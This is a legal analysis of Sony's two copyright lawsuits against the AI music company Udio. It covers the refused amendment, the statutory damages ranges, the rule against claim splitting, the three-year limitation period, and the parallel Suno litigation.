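Sony's strongest argument is that Udio caused much of the delay and then benefited from it. Udio would not say before the lawsuit what it had copied, and once the suit began, it let Sony's experts see the training data only under tight restrictions. A plaintiff in that position will be slow to finish its list of recordings, and the defendant can then object that the list is late. If judges routinely accept that objection, AI companies have a reason to hand over their data as slowly as the rules allow.

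Udio's secrecy explains why the first complaint contained only a sample. It also explains part of the thirteen months between the inspection protocol and the motion, since Sony could not take the files away and run them through Audible Magic, but it does not obviously explain all of that time. Confidentiality terms of this kind are normal in AI copyright cases, as Suno's lawyers pointed out with examples from suits against OpenAI and Anthropic, and the labels' lawyers could have planned for them.

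Both sides were also partly responsible for the slow start. In the March 2025 letter, the labels accused Udio of opening negotiations with "flatly unreasonable positions" and later retreating from them. Udio said the labels had done the same. The labels had at first wanted to withhold ownership documents until they had a final list of recordings, but changed their minds in February 2025, three days after Udio sent them a draft motion to force production.

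Hellerstein could have reduced the problem a year earlier by tying the deadline for the list to the end of the inspection. Everyone knew in April 2025 that the labels had yet to work through the data and expected to add recordings. He chose to leave the matter for a later motion. That left him free to decide either way, but it meant Sony would do the expensive work of identifying its recordings without knowing whether it could use the results in this case.

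The judge can decide fair use without the extra recordings, and that is the best answer to Sony's complaint. Udio collected and processed its training files for one purpose. It is accused of copying whole recordings, all of them creative works. The first three fair use factors should therefore come out much the same for 333 recordings as for 30,442. The fourth factor, the effect on the market, could vary more because a current hit and an obscure album track earn money in different ways, but 333 recordings give experts a reasonable amount to work with. Adding more recordings therefore doesn't seem worth a long delay, whoever was to blame for the timing.

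This answer is strong against Sony's main request but much weaker against its alternative. If 333 recordings are enough to decide fair use, Hellerstein could have let Sony add the others and set them aside until he had decided it. Latham's lawyers also told the Massachusetts court that market harm must be judged on the actual works in the suit, and that a finding about some recordings does not carry over to others. If they are right, a ruling on the 333 will leave more unresolved than Udio might like. They could reply that the other recordings belong in a separate lawsuit.

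On balance, Hellerstein had good grounds for refusing to open discovery on 30,000 more recordings in June 2026. His grounds for rejecting the postponement look weaker, though Sony made it easier to reject by leaving the market evidence out of its offer. An appeals court would defer heavily to him on either point, because it reviews such refusals only for abuse of discretion. Sony would ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

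His argument about delay depends partly on how close the case was to a fair use ruling, and it was not very close. After the order, Suno's lawyers urged the Massachusetts judge to follow it and refuse the labels there too, stressing that their own case was further along. "Unlike in Udio", witnesses were already giving depositions and the court had set a deadline for motions that could decide the case. The comparison also shows how much remained to be done in New York, where the deadline for document production had slipped by two months even without the new recordings.

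The case has continued to move slowly. On December 1, 2026, another judge, Jeannette A. Vargas, gave Udio until December 18 to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). Music Business Worldwide described the logs as records of what users typed and the tracks they received. Sony and Udio had jointly asked for the extra time and had hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample. It was their second request for an extension on the logs alone, and the court had already granted ten earlier requests. The court has adjourned all conferences without setting new dates.

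Five months later, the fair use ruling that Hellerstein wanted to protect from delay was still some way off, even with only the 333 recordings in the case. Adding 30,000 recordings could have delayed it further, because the work of proving ownership would have come on top of the delays that happened anyway.

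## How the number of recordings affects the possible damages

Hellerstein's order limited both the evidence and the possible damages in the original action. A copyright owner that wins can claim either its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which depend on the number of works and don't require proof of loss. Sony can choose between them until final judgment and has kept both options open, but statutory damages suit it better. To prove an actual loss, it would need something like the price of a licence to train on one recording in early 2024, when the market for such licences had barely begun.

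### One award for each recording

Under section 504(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), an infringer ordinarily owes between $750 and $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so. The section leaves the exact figure to "the court", but the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) that either side may have a jury set it.

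Making more copies of the same work does not increase the number of awards, according to the official notes in the U.S. Code. Sony alleges that Udio copied each recording more than once and still keeps the files in a library for future models. Even if Sony proves all of that, it gets only one award per recording.

Under the Copyright Act of 1909, courts awarded damages per copy or performance. In 1961 the Copyright Office proposed a single award for all the infringements in a lawsuit, but some copyright owners objected, according to comments that the library association ARL (2008) published on a later bill. Congress eventually settled on one award per work. Under the 1961 proposal, Sony would have had much less to gain from adding 30,000 recordings.

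The table multiplies each statutory amount by the number of recordings in the two cases.

| Award per recording | 333 recordings (original action) | 30,117 recordings (second action) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent infringement) | $66,600 | about $6.0 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $249,750 | about $22.6 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $9.99 million | about $903.5 million |
| $150,000 (willful maximum) | $49.95 million | about $4.52 billion |

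The second list is about 90 times as long as the first, so every total is about 90 times as large. Even the ordinary minimum for the second list is more than twice the ordinary maximum for the first.

### Why the maximum is not a forecast

Sony would receive $4.52 billion only if it won on every recording, proved that Udio infringed all of them willfully and persuaded a jury to award the maximum each time. In its July complaint, Sony Music (2026) asked for "up to" $150,000 per work, as plaintiffs often do. Fortune (2026) reported that Sony and Warner are seeking the same maximum from the AI company Anthropic for each song it infringed willfully.

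In August, Udio told the court that any infringement was innocent and that damages could be as low as $200 per work, which would come to just over $6 million for the second list, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was 'quintessential fair use'*.

Innocence will be hard for Udio to prove. In the Second Circuit's *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc* (2010), the music wholesaler Orchard succeeded with this defence because its supplier had promised in a contract that Orchard's use of two albums would not infringe any copyright. In its April answer in the original action, Udio claims that it had an "express or implied license", but only in a single sentence that does not identify one. Sony also says that its official uploads to YouTube carry the ℗ symbol, which marks a copyrighted sound recording.

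Whether Udio infringed willfully is less certain. The Second Circuit requires proof that the infringer knew it was infringing or "recklessly disregarded the possibility". Sony points out that Udio's terms of service in April 2024 already required users to grant it a licence to train on whatever they uploaded, and argues that Udio therefore knew it needed permission. The clause is some evidence of that, but a company can easily add one and may do so out of caution. The labels' letter demanding that Udio stop copying is dated April 25, 2024, two weeks after the launch, so it is better evidence about later copying than about the copying done to train the first models.

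Udio can reply that it believed training was fair use, and that when it launched, no US court had ruled on whether training a generative model qualified. A jury could reject the fair use defence and still accept that Udio honestly believed this and had some reason to. In that case the ordinary range of damages would apply, and the maximum for the second list would fall from $4.52 billion to $903.5 million.

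A jury still has a lot of freedom within the range. Courts in New York consider the infringer's state of mind, what it saved and earned, what the owner lost, how much deterrence is needed and how the parties behaved. In *Bryant*, neither side proved its case about the state of mind of the supplier, Media Right, and the trial judge awarded only $1,000 per album because the revenues were very low. Udio says Sony has "suffered no provable injury". That would not rule out statutory damages, but it would be a reason to keep them low. Sony can answer that Udio saved the cost of licences, which it has since agreed to buy from other music companies.

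Juries can also award very different damages on the same facts. Three successive juries ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who had shared 24 songs online, to pay $9,250, $80,000 and $62,500 per song. An appeals court restored the lowest figure in 2012. The Constitution bars awards that are wildly out of proportion to the offence, so a judge could reduce a multibillion-dollar verdict.

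A longer list may also lead a jury to choose a lower amount per work. Jurors who thought Udio should pay $100 million in total could award about $3,320 for each of the 30,117 recordings. With only 333 recordings, even the maximum award for willful infringement on each one would total less than $100 million.

### Recordings that may not qualify

Some recordings may not qualify for statutory damages. Under 17 U.S.C. 412, an owner generally cannot claim them for a published work if the infringement began before registration, unless the owner registered the work within three months of publication. Suppose Sony released a single in early January 2024 and Udio copied it in February. Sony could claim statutory damages if it registered the single by early April. If it waited until June, it could not claim them, but it could still sue for its actual losses.

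If Sony registered a recording only after Udio began copying it, Sony might not be able to recover statutory damages even for copying that took place after registration. In *Troll Co. v. Uneeda Doll* (2007), the Second Circuit held that the bar on statutory damages also applies to later infringement of a work if the same defendant began infringing it before registration.

Sony says every recording on its July list made after the 1972 cut-off has a registration certificate, but it gives no registration dates in the body of the complaint. Udio argued in its April answer that some or all of the registrations in the original action were invalid or failed to meet the statutory requirements. The timing rule is most likely to be a problem for recent releases, since Sony had decades to register older ones before Udio existed.

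Recordings made before the 1972 date qualify through a different process, in which the owner files a schedule listing them and the Copyright Office adds it to its public index. The office says statutory damages are generally available only for unauthorised uses more than 90 days after indexing. Sony omitted this condition when it wrote in July that an owner can recover statutory damages once the office has indexed a recording. Sony will therefore have to compare the index dates with the dates of Udio's copying.

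Each recording that fails these tests lowers the maximum by $150,000. If a tenth of the second list failed, the maximum would drop by about $450 million but still exceed $4 billion.

### Whether an album counts as one work

For statutory damages, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. A court might treat an album as a compilation, so a ten-track album could count as either one work or ten.

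*Bryant* concerned two albums, *Songs for Dogs* and *Songs for Cats*, with ten songs on each. The owners asked for 40 awards, one for each song from each of two infringers. The trial judge made four, one for each album from each infringer, for a total of $2,400. The Second Circuit agreed because the owners had chosen to issue the songs as albums. It applied this reasoning even though Orchard, one of the infringers, had sold some of the songs individually, and even if each song had its own copyright. Several other appeals courts ask whether a part of a larger product has its own economic value, but the Second Circuit declined to adopt that test.

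The same court, the Second Circuit, reached a result more favourable to record companies in 2016 in *EMI Christian Music Grp., Inc. et al. v. MP3tunes, LLC et al*. The case concerned an online music storage service and songs that the labels had sold both on albums and individually. The jury found that each song was available as a single when the infringement took place, and the court allowed a separate award for each one. An EMI executive had testified that the company sold 95 to 98 per cent of its catalogue individually.

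The two decisions are consistent because both depend on how the owner issued the music. But after digital stores made it normal to sell tracks separately, the exception covered most of the commercial catalogue. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Another Tortured DMCA Online Safe Harbor Ruling*, wrote that the rule of one award per album seemed to be "now defunct". In a brief in *Sony v. Cox*, a piracy case against an internet provider, the National Music Publishers' Association (2021) argued that separate tracks deserve separate awards "even when in albums".

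The rule could still reduce Sony's total. Suppose all 30,117 recordings come from albums and Sony has listed ten tracks from each. If Sony had sold none of the tracks separately, there would be about 3,012 works, and the maximum for willful infringement would fall to about $452 million. If it had sold 95 per cent of them separately, as EMI did, there would be about 28,760 works and the maximum would be about $4.3 billion. The second is much more likely for a modern catalogue. The reduction would also be smaller if Sony had listed only one or two tracks from many of the albums.

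Sony says that it commercially exploited every recording on the list at all relevant times. That does not establish that it sold each one individually on the date Udio copied it. The MP3tunes jury had to decide the same question about the recordings in that case. Sony may be able to use sales databases to prove individual sales for thousands of tracks at once, but the parties could also dispute this fact for each recording.

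Udio could not reduce the number of works by arguing that its training dataset is a single compilation. In *WB Music v. RTV* (2006), the Second Circuit held that a compilation made without the owners' permission does not count as one work. The defendants had put 13 of the plaintiffs' works on seven compact discs, and the trial judge had wrongly based the damages on the number of discs.

### The separate damages for circumvention

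Sony also wants damages for the way Udio got the recordings from YouTube. Section 1203 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code allows between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, on top of any damages for copying. If Udio committed one act per recording, Sony could claim between $66,600 and $832,500 in the original action, and between about $6.0 million and $75.3 million in the second action.

One act per recording is only an assumption. Udio may have downloaded several uploads of the same song, which would increase the count. Udio could also argue that running one program to collect many files was a single act. The registration deadline and the rule on albums do not apply to circumvention damages, because Congress limited both to damages for infringement. If Udio proved that it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law, the court could reduce the circumvention damages to nothing, whereas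 the minimum for innocent copying is $200 per work.

These sums are small compared with the possible infringement damages, but they could matter if Udio wins on fair use. Sony argues that fair use is no defence to circumvention, so these might be the only damages still in dispute. Udio argues that the labels cannot bring the circumvention claim because they are not "person[s] injured" by the alleged circumvention.

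### What similar cases have produced

Sony has won a large award of this kind before, but lost it on appeal. In *Sony v. Cox*, a jury found Cox liable for its customers' piracy of 10,017 works and awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, or about $99,830 per work. The Fourth Circuit's opinion, reproduced in Cox's *Petition Appendix* (2024) to the Supreme Court, upheld one ground of liability, reversed the other and ordered a new trial on damages. In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the remaining ground too, holding that an internet provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing.

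That reasoning would not protect Udio, because Sony accuses Udio of doing the copying itself. The verdict is therefore still a useful example of what a jury may award when it finds willful infringement of thousands of works. At the same rate per recording, Udio would owe about $33 million for 333 recordings and $3 billion for 30,117. But the record companies in *Cox* never got to keep the award, so the case also shows that a verdict does not guarantee payment.

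A closer comparison is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the company over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, after the judge refused to treat its pirated library as fair use. He preliminarily approved the settlement that September. The payment per book was four times the ordinary minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum for willful infringement. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but the settlement covered only books that met registration deadlines similar to those Sony faces.

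At $3,000 per work, the original action would be worth about $1 million and the second about $90 million. Udio might pay less, since it has not lost a ruling on fair use and is a much smaller company than Anthropic. Sony could ask for more because Udio's product makes music that competes with Sony's. Udio's settlements with Universal and Warner would be better guides, but the parties have not published the amounts.

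### The pressure to settle

Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) argued that even a small chance of owing $4.5 billion gives Udio a strong incentive to negotiate a licence. The incentive exists even if no one expects the maximum award. Suppose Udio thought it had a one-in-five chance of losing and that a jury would then award $5,000 per recording. Its expected loss would be $333,000 on the original list, probably less than the cost of a trial, and about $30 million on the second list.

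Sony wants the larger figure so that damages are "commensurate with the scope of Udio's massive infringement", and it warns that no rational company will buy what it can take for free. If Sony's count is right, Udio copied hundreds of thousands of Sony's recordings. If damages covered only the 333 recordings and the jury found no willfulness, Udio would owe at most $9.99 million, which might be less than a licence would have cost.

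Defendants see the same pressure as unfair. ARL's 2008 comments describe companies that believe in good faith they would win but cannot afford to fight because losing would ruin them. This fits Udio's position fairly well, since the law on AI training is unsettled and the minimum for the second list alone is $22.6 million unless Udio proves innocence. Udio also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, saying they have tried to extend an unlawful monopoly over music.

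Both arguments have merit, but they concern different parts of the damages range. An award of a few thousand dollars per recording could deter copying without coming close to the maximum. But a defendant must decide whether to settle before it knows how much a jury would award.

Adding recordings increases the pressure on Udio only up to a point. Sony cannot collect more than Udio has, so once a judgment would bankrupt the company, more recordings would add little to what Sony could recover. For a startup, $900 million and $4.5 billion may be the same threat, and even the $49.95 million ceiling in the original action could be serious.

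Hellerstein's order did little to relieve the pressure, because Udio already knew that Sony could sue over the other recordings separately.

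## Sony's second lawsuit and the rule against splitting a claim

On July 20, 2026, three weeks after Hellerstein's order and with the original case still pending, ten Sony companies sued Udio again in the same court, this time over 30,117 recordings. A new lawsuit avoids the problem of amending late, but it runs into the rule against splitting a claim, under which US courts expect a plaintiff to bring all its claims against a defendant over one set of events in a single case.

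### The new complaint

The second lawsuit makes the same three claims as the first, two for infringement and one for circumvention. Sony identifies YT-DLP as the tool Udio used to download from YouTube, and also sues ten unnamed defendants who may have helped Udio collect the files.

Sony Music asks for damages, legal costs, interest, a declaration that Udio infringed willfully, and a preliminary and permanent injunction. The injunction would protect all recordings in which the ten companies hold rights, listed or not. Sony calls the list a "non-exhaustive, illustrative sampling" and twice reserves the right to add to it.

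Only three of the ten companies are plaintiffs in the original action. The other seven are Alamo, LaFace, Records Label, Sony Music Entertainment US Latin, Ultra, Volcano and Zomba. Sony Music had already tried to bring all seven into the first case by listing them as plaintiffs in its May 2026 draft.

Sony also cites recent events in its complaint. It argues that Udio's licensing deals, including one with the music company Believe, prove that a market for training licences exists. It also quotes a May 2026 interview in which Sanchez said that more than 90 per cent of users ask for music in the style of a favourite artist or song.

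Sony also alleges that Udio kept the recordings after training its models, in a "permanent database or central library" that it can use to retrain models, test them and develop new products. A similar theory succeeded against Anthropic in *Bartz*, where the judge held that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. If a court treated Udio's files the same way, Sony could win damages even if it lost on training.

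That is a harder case to make against Udio. Anthropic took its books from pirate sites, while Udio took recordings from a site where the labels had put many of them. The Copyright Act also gives owners control over making copies, but no separate right to stop someone from keeping one. So Sony would have to show that Udio made copies to build the library, or made further copies from it later. Sony states as fact that Udio kept the recordings, but it describes the permanent library only "upon information and belief", the usual wording for something a plaintiff suspects and hopes to prove.

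### Sony's use of the June 29 order

Sony presents the new lawsuit as one Hellerstein had already approved. According to the complaint, he recognised that Sony could seek to stop infringement and recover damages for "all copyrighted works", but wrote that "there is no requirement that it be done" in the original action. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* describes that language as Sony's basis for filing.

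Sony's reading is reasonable. If it had a right to pursue the other recordings and did not have to do so in the original action, the obvious alternative was another lawsuit. But Hellerstein was deciding a motion to amend, and the words Sony quotes do not address the rule against splitting a claim. Sony overstates the sentence's legal weight by calling it a holding.

Sony also relies on the order for its right to add more recordings later, but the order's support for that is much weaker. If Sony waits until the second action is well advanced and then asks to add another 100,000 recordings, Udio can make the same objections that succeeded in June.

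### Claim splitting and claim preclusion

Two related rules limit repeated lawsuits. Claim preclusion, also called res judicata, applies after a case ends in a final judgment on the merits. It bars every claim that the plaintiff raised or could have raised in that case, as long as the new case involves the same parties or others in privity with them, meaning so closely connected that the law treats them as the same. For example, a driver who sues over a damaged car and wins generally can't sue again over a leg broken in the same crash.

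Claim splitting means suing the same defendant twice over what the law treats as one claim. A defendant can invoke the rule against it while both cases are open, without waiting for a judgment in the first. The judge can then choose to dismiss the second case, pause it until the first is over, or combine the two.

There is no final judgment between Sony and Udio, so for now Udio can rely only on the rule against claim splitting. Once the original action ended, claim preclusion could also block the second action, even though Sony filed it before then. Even if Sony won damages on 333 recordings, a court that treated all the copying as one claim could bar it from suing over the rest.

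### Plaintiffs who sue again after a refused amendment

A plaintiff who loses a motion to amend is not normally entitled to start again with a new lawsuit. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Judgments, a summary of the law that judges often follow, claim preclusion can apply even if the judge in the first case refused to let the plaintiff add the new matter because the request came too late. The plaintiff's remedy is to appeal the refusal. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025) raised the possibility that preclusion would bar a claim that music publishers had not been allowed to add to their suit against Anthropic.

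The leading Second Circuit case on duplicate lawsuits is *Curtis v. Citibank* (2000). Employees who accused the bank of race discrimination had tried to expand their complaint too late, so they put the additional allegations into a second lawsuit. The trial judge dismissed it as a duplicate. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims about events the employees could have raised in time in the first case, because a plaintiff cannot use a second complaint to get around the rules on amendment. But it revived claims about events after the first lawsuit began, because a plaintiff has no duty to keep updating a complaint as new events occur.

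The Second Circuit decided *Northern Assurance v. Square D* the same year. An insurer had asked too late to add Square D, an electrical equipment manufacturer, to an existing lawsuit, and then sued the company separately. The trial judge held that claim preclusion barred the new suit. The Second Circuit disagreed because Square D had never been a party to the first case. It explained that when a claim is barred after a refused amendment, the reason is that the plaintiff should have brought it against the same defendant in the first case. The refusal itself does not bar the claim and only shows that the plaintiff is now trying to bring it in a second case.

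*Curtis* is therefore Udio's best authority. *Northern Assurance* does not help Sony much, because Udio has been the defendant since June 2024 and Sony can't say it is suing a new defendant.

### Whether the two cases are one claim

Federal courts define a claim by its facts. They ask whether the events are connected in time, place, origin and motive, whether trying them together would be convenient, and whether the parties would expect to treat them as a unit.

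Udio can argue that it collected all the recordings for one purpose and used them to build the same models. Sony's own statements support that argument. In its new complaint, Sony describes the case as "like the prior lawsuit" and says Udio has already admitted "the essential facts" behind it. Sony made the same point to Hellerstein in May, when it wanted a single case.

Sony's answer is that each recording is a separate claim, with its own copyright to prove. It can say that a label that sues a pirate over one album does not give up its rights in the rest of its catalogue. The separate statutory award for each work supports this to some extent, as does Hellerstein's insistence on separate proof for each copyright, which helped Udio when he ordered the deposit copies.

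The June ruling creates another difficulty for Udio. Hellerstein refused the amendment because 30,000 more recordings would have greatly expanded the case, which suggests that they would not be convenient to try with the first 333. Courts can also hold a party to a position that won it an earlier ruling, which is a greater risk for Udio than for Sony because Sony's argument in May failed. Udio can reply that its positions are consistent, because thousands of recordings can come from one course of copying and still require months of extra evidence.

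Udio has the better argument on copying before June 24, 2024, when the original action began. A trial over either list of recordings would cover the same downloads, the same software and the same defence. The separate ownership evidence matters, but the law treats several injuries from one event as one claim, even though the plaintiff usually has to prove each injury separately.

Udio's position is weaker on later copying. Under *Curtis*, Sony can bring a separate lawsuit over events after the first complaint, and it alleges that Udio uses its stored recordings to train "successive generations" of models. The Supreme Court similarly allowed a trademark dispute involving different marks and later conduct in *Lucky Brand Dungarees v. Marcel Fashions Group* (2020). Udio might argue that the cut-off should be October 6, 2025, when the labels amended their complaint and could have added later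 events. That argument is harder to make because, under *Curtis*, plaintiffs need not keep their complaints up to date.

Later copying could save nearly all of the second action's value, because Sony needs only one infringement of each recording to claim an award. If a judge threw out the claims over copying before June 2024, Sony could still claim an award for every recording on the list by proving that Udio made a new copy of each one for a model it trained in 2025. But the complaint does not date the copying of individual recordings, so Sony would need more evidence from Udio's files.

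### Whether the new plaintiffs make a difference

The seven new labels have the strongest technical argument against dismissal. They were not parties to the original action, and a court does not automatically bind a company to the result of a lawsuit its parent brought. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit does not bind outsiders merely because someone with similar interests brought it. LaFace could argue that nobody was suing over its recordings in the first case.

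Udio would reply that the ten companies act as one. They share an address and lawyers, and the complaint describes them as together comprising "one of the world's foremost record companies". One passage treats all ten as having sued in June 2024, though only three did. A judge managing two overlapping cases could reasonably treat the companies as a single party.

This argument cannot save the whole lawsuit, because it does not help with recordings that belong to the three original plaintiffs. The body of the complaint does not specify how many of the 30,117 recordings those three own. If Sony Music Entertainment owns most of them, the presence of the new labels would save only a small part of the case.

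### Whether Sony had a fair chance to sue earlier

The plaintiffs in *Curtis* were trying to avoid the consequences of their own delay, but Sony can argue that Udio's secrecy caused much of the delay here.

Discovering more evidence does not usually excuse a plaintiff from claim preclusion, unless the defendant hid the evidence or the plaintiff could not have found it with reasonable effort. That exception helps Sony for the period before it could inspect the training data, but much less for the year or more between the inspection arrangements and its motion.

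The June order may matter more than any of these arguments, because the Restatement makes an exception to claim preclusion when the judge in the first case expressly reserves the plaintiff's right to bring a second. Hellerstein's sentence is less clear than the usual reservation, which names the claims and says that the judgment does not affect them. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the Massachusetts judge in the Suno case was more direct and said the extra recordings belonged in a parallel case. Still, it would be unfair to refuse an amendment partly because Sony could sue elsewhere, and then dismiss the second suit because Sony brought it separately.

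Sony would certainly also quote Latham's argument for Suno that the labels should file a new suit, although Suno's statements do not bind Udio.

A complete dismissal is unlikely. Udio has a respectable argument that the earlier copying is all one claim, but Sony can point to Hellerstein's sentence, the later copying and the seven plaintiffs who were not in the first case. The judge could also pause the second action, instead of dismissing it, until the court in the first has ruled on fair use.

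Udio still has a strong reason to seek dismissal, because it would remove most of the damages Udio could owe. It also has a reason to object early, because the Restatement makes an exception to the rule when a defendant accepts the splitting of a claim. A defendant that lets two cases run without complaint may lose the right to object later.

### The three-year limit

Section 507(b) of the Copyright Act requires a plaintiff to sue "within three years after the claim accrued". It applies to all three of Sony's claims. The original action stopped the three-year period for the recordings listed in it, but the period kept running for all the others.

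In the Second Circuit, the time limit for a copyright claim starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care, as the court held in *Psihoyos v. John Wiley & Sons* (2014). A stricter rule would start it on the day of the copying. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court assumed that the discovery rule applied without deciding whether it does, so a careful plaintiff plans for both rules.

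Udio must have copied the recordings behind its first public model before it launched on April 10, 2024. Under the stricter rule, the three years to sue over that copying would therefore end by April 10, 2027, and earlier for files that Udio downloaded earlier. Under the discovery rule, Udio could argue that the three years began with the labels' letter of April 25, 2024, and would end in late April 2027. Even if they began only when the labels sued, they would end on June 24, 2027.

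Sony might argue for a later start, because it did not know that Udio had copied a particular recording until Audible Magic matched it. But Sony's own complaint weakens this argument. Sony says it inferred that Udio's dataset "must have included" its recordings because such models need so much data, and that it began trying to identify them when Udio launched. A court could well decide that Sony knew enough in 2024 to start investigating, even without a list of the copied recordings.

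Waiting for the original action to finish would therefore have been very risky for Sony. Bot Mutiny reported that the parties were still exchanging evidence in December 2026, so a final judgment before June 2027 looks very unlikely. If Sony had waited and then won on fair use, Udio could have argued that it was too late to sue over the copying for its first models.

Sony would still have had claims over more recent copying. The Supreme Court held in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014) that each new act of infringement starts its own three-year period. The allegation about the stored library also helps Sony here, because any new copies Udio makes from that library for a later model would start their own period. But Sony would have had to prove those copies recording by recording, and it could avoid the problem by filing in July 2026.

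The refused amendment could have dated Sony's new claims back to June 24, 2024, because Rule 15(c) lets a court treat an added claim as part of the original complaint if it arises from the same conduct. The second action counts only from July 20, 2026, so under the stricter rule Sony cannot sue over copying from before July 20, 2023. Udio launched almost nine months after that date, so the loss may be small.

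The time limit also affects what a judge should do with the second action. A dismissal "without prejudice" normally lets the plaintiff file again, but the time limit keeps running. If a judge dismissed the case that way in the summer of 2027, Sony might no longer be able to sue over the earliest copying. Pausing the case instead would keep the July 2026 filing date and spare both sides the work of proving who owns 30,117 recordings before anyone knows whether ownership matters.

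### The status of the second action

Little information is available about the case after July. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World predicted in *After Judge Hellerstein denies leave to amend to add 30,000 songs* (2026) that both Udio cases would end up before one judge, as happened with the publishers' two suits against Anthropic. At the end of August, its map of pending cases, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), still listed Hellerstein for the first action and no judge for the second. Vargas signed the December 1 order in the original action, but that does not establish which judge has the second.

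Udio probably answered the July complaint in August, when, Music Business Worldwide reported, it told the court that any infringement was innocent. Udio had already answered in the original action in April, and Hellerstein had refused to allow a new complaint there, so the August filing was most likely made in the second lawsuit. If so, Udio responded to the allegations without first moving to dismiss the whole case. It could still raise claim splitting as a defence.

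No motion to dismiss, pause or combine the second action had surfaced by December 5, 2026. Udio could ask for a pause, as Anthropic did in March (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers’ Second Lawsuit*, 2026) and Suno did on October 30 (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

Combining the two Udio cases for all purposes would make less sense at this stage, because it would put the 30,000 recordings back into the case Hellerstein had just excluded them from. A judge could combine the cases for the fair use question alone, but Udio would probably then demand market evidence on the longer list of recordings.

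## How judges in other AI copyright cases treated late additions

Judges in several other cases have decided whether a copyright owner could expand a lawsuit against an AI company after learning more about what the company had copied. The closest comparison is the labels' suit against Suno in Massachusetts, where Universal and Sony asked to add recordings one day before Sony did in New York. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused on August 18, 2026. A judge in California also refused a late addition by music publishers suing Anthropic. In other cases judges allowed late additions, including one from plaintiffs who had no good excuse for waiting.

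### The request in the Suno case

The labels sued Suno on the same day as Udio, over 560 recordings. In May 2026, UMG and Sony's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) asked the court to add 61,026 more. Press reports often give 61,026 as the proposed total, but the labels wrote of adding that many "to this case". Either way, the list would have grown more than a hundredfold. Fewer than 560 of the original recordings may have remained, because the labels acknowledged in a footnote that the list had included recordings belonging to Warner, which had since settled.

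The added recordings would have exposed Suno to about $9.2 billion in damages at the maximum for willful infringement, compared with $84 million for the original 560. Investors had valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June.

The labels blamed Suno for the timing. They had asked for its training data in their first discovery requests, on August 19, 2024, but the two sides had to negotiate separate rules for inspecting source code and training data. The labels' experts first saw the data on April 15, 2025. They planned to make fingerprints of the files in a secure room and then send the fingerprints to Audible Magic. Suno agreed to the fingerprinting on June 27 but withdrew its consent on July 8, after the labels had told it that their experts were about to travel.

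Suno's lawyers replied that the labels could not have used the fingerprints until both sides agreed on the second stage, and that the experts later needed only about ten days to collect them. By that reasoning, the withdrawal caused a delay of about ten days.

The argument over the second stage took much longer. Suno did not want information about its training data going to an outside company without tighter controls. The dispute reached a magistrate judge, Paul Levenson, on July 31. The two sides describe his response differently, though both accounts could be accurate. The labels say he was sceptical of Suno's security concerns. Suno stresses that he suggested running only a sample of the data through Audible Magic, which would have reduced those concerns.

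According to Suno (2026), the labels then made the negotiations harder by asking the company to stipulate that they owned valid copyrights, eligible for statutory damages, in an unspecified number of works. They also wanted to see matches for recordings owned by rival music companies. Suno objected that this would reveal how much of their competitors' music it had used, which was irrelevant to the labels' own claims. On October 21, the labels offered to exclude those matches, and Suno accepted the next day.

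Thirteen months passed between the first inspection and the motion. The two sides spent about five of them negotiating over Audible Magic, and they share responsibility for that delay. The labels alone were responsible for about five more, including the four they spent deciding which recordings to assert.

The labels' description makes those four months look more reasonable than Suno's does. For newer recordings, Sony's staff collected the registration certificates for each matched artist, looked up the registered recordings' identifying codes in an internal database, and compared the codes by hand with the Audible Magic results. They then removed recordings to which Sony's US rights had clearly expired. Universal started partly from recordings it had asserted in earlier lawsuits, and checked with artists' representatives before including some performers.

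The labels called their Suno list a "representative subset" of the millions of their recordings they had found in Suno's data, but they selected recordings partly because the ownership records were easy to find. Sony probably chose its Udio list the same way, in which case that list would also favour older and better-documented recordings.

The labels noted that the test for prejudice is whether an amendment would harm the defendant unfairly. They argued that Suno had hidden what it copied, so it could not call a longer list of recordings unfair, and that refusing the amendment would reward it for copying on such a scale. They also said they would need no further evidence from Suno because the theory of infringement would stay the same.

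As in New York, the record labels offered to postpone evidence about ownership until after the fair use motions. They added that Suno could still contest ownership of the recordings on the existing list during those motions. The judge would then have had a full record of ownership for at least some recordings when he considered fair use.

In one argument, the labels wrongly claimed that Suno had admitted training on tens of millions of recordings they owned, so their ownership should not seriously be in dispute. Suno had admitted only that the tens of millions of recordings it used "presumably included" some of theirs.

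### Suno's objections and the Udio order

The labels faced a harder legal test in Massachusetts than in New York. The deadline for amendments had passed about a year and a half earlier, and the labels accepted that they had to show good cause to amend. The case was also further along. Suno's lawyers had more than a dozen depositions to schedule, including depositions of witnesses who would testify for the labels about the asserted works.

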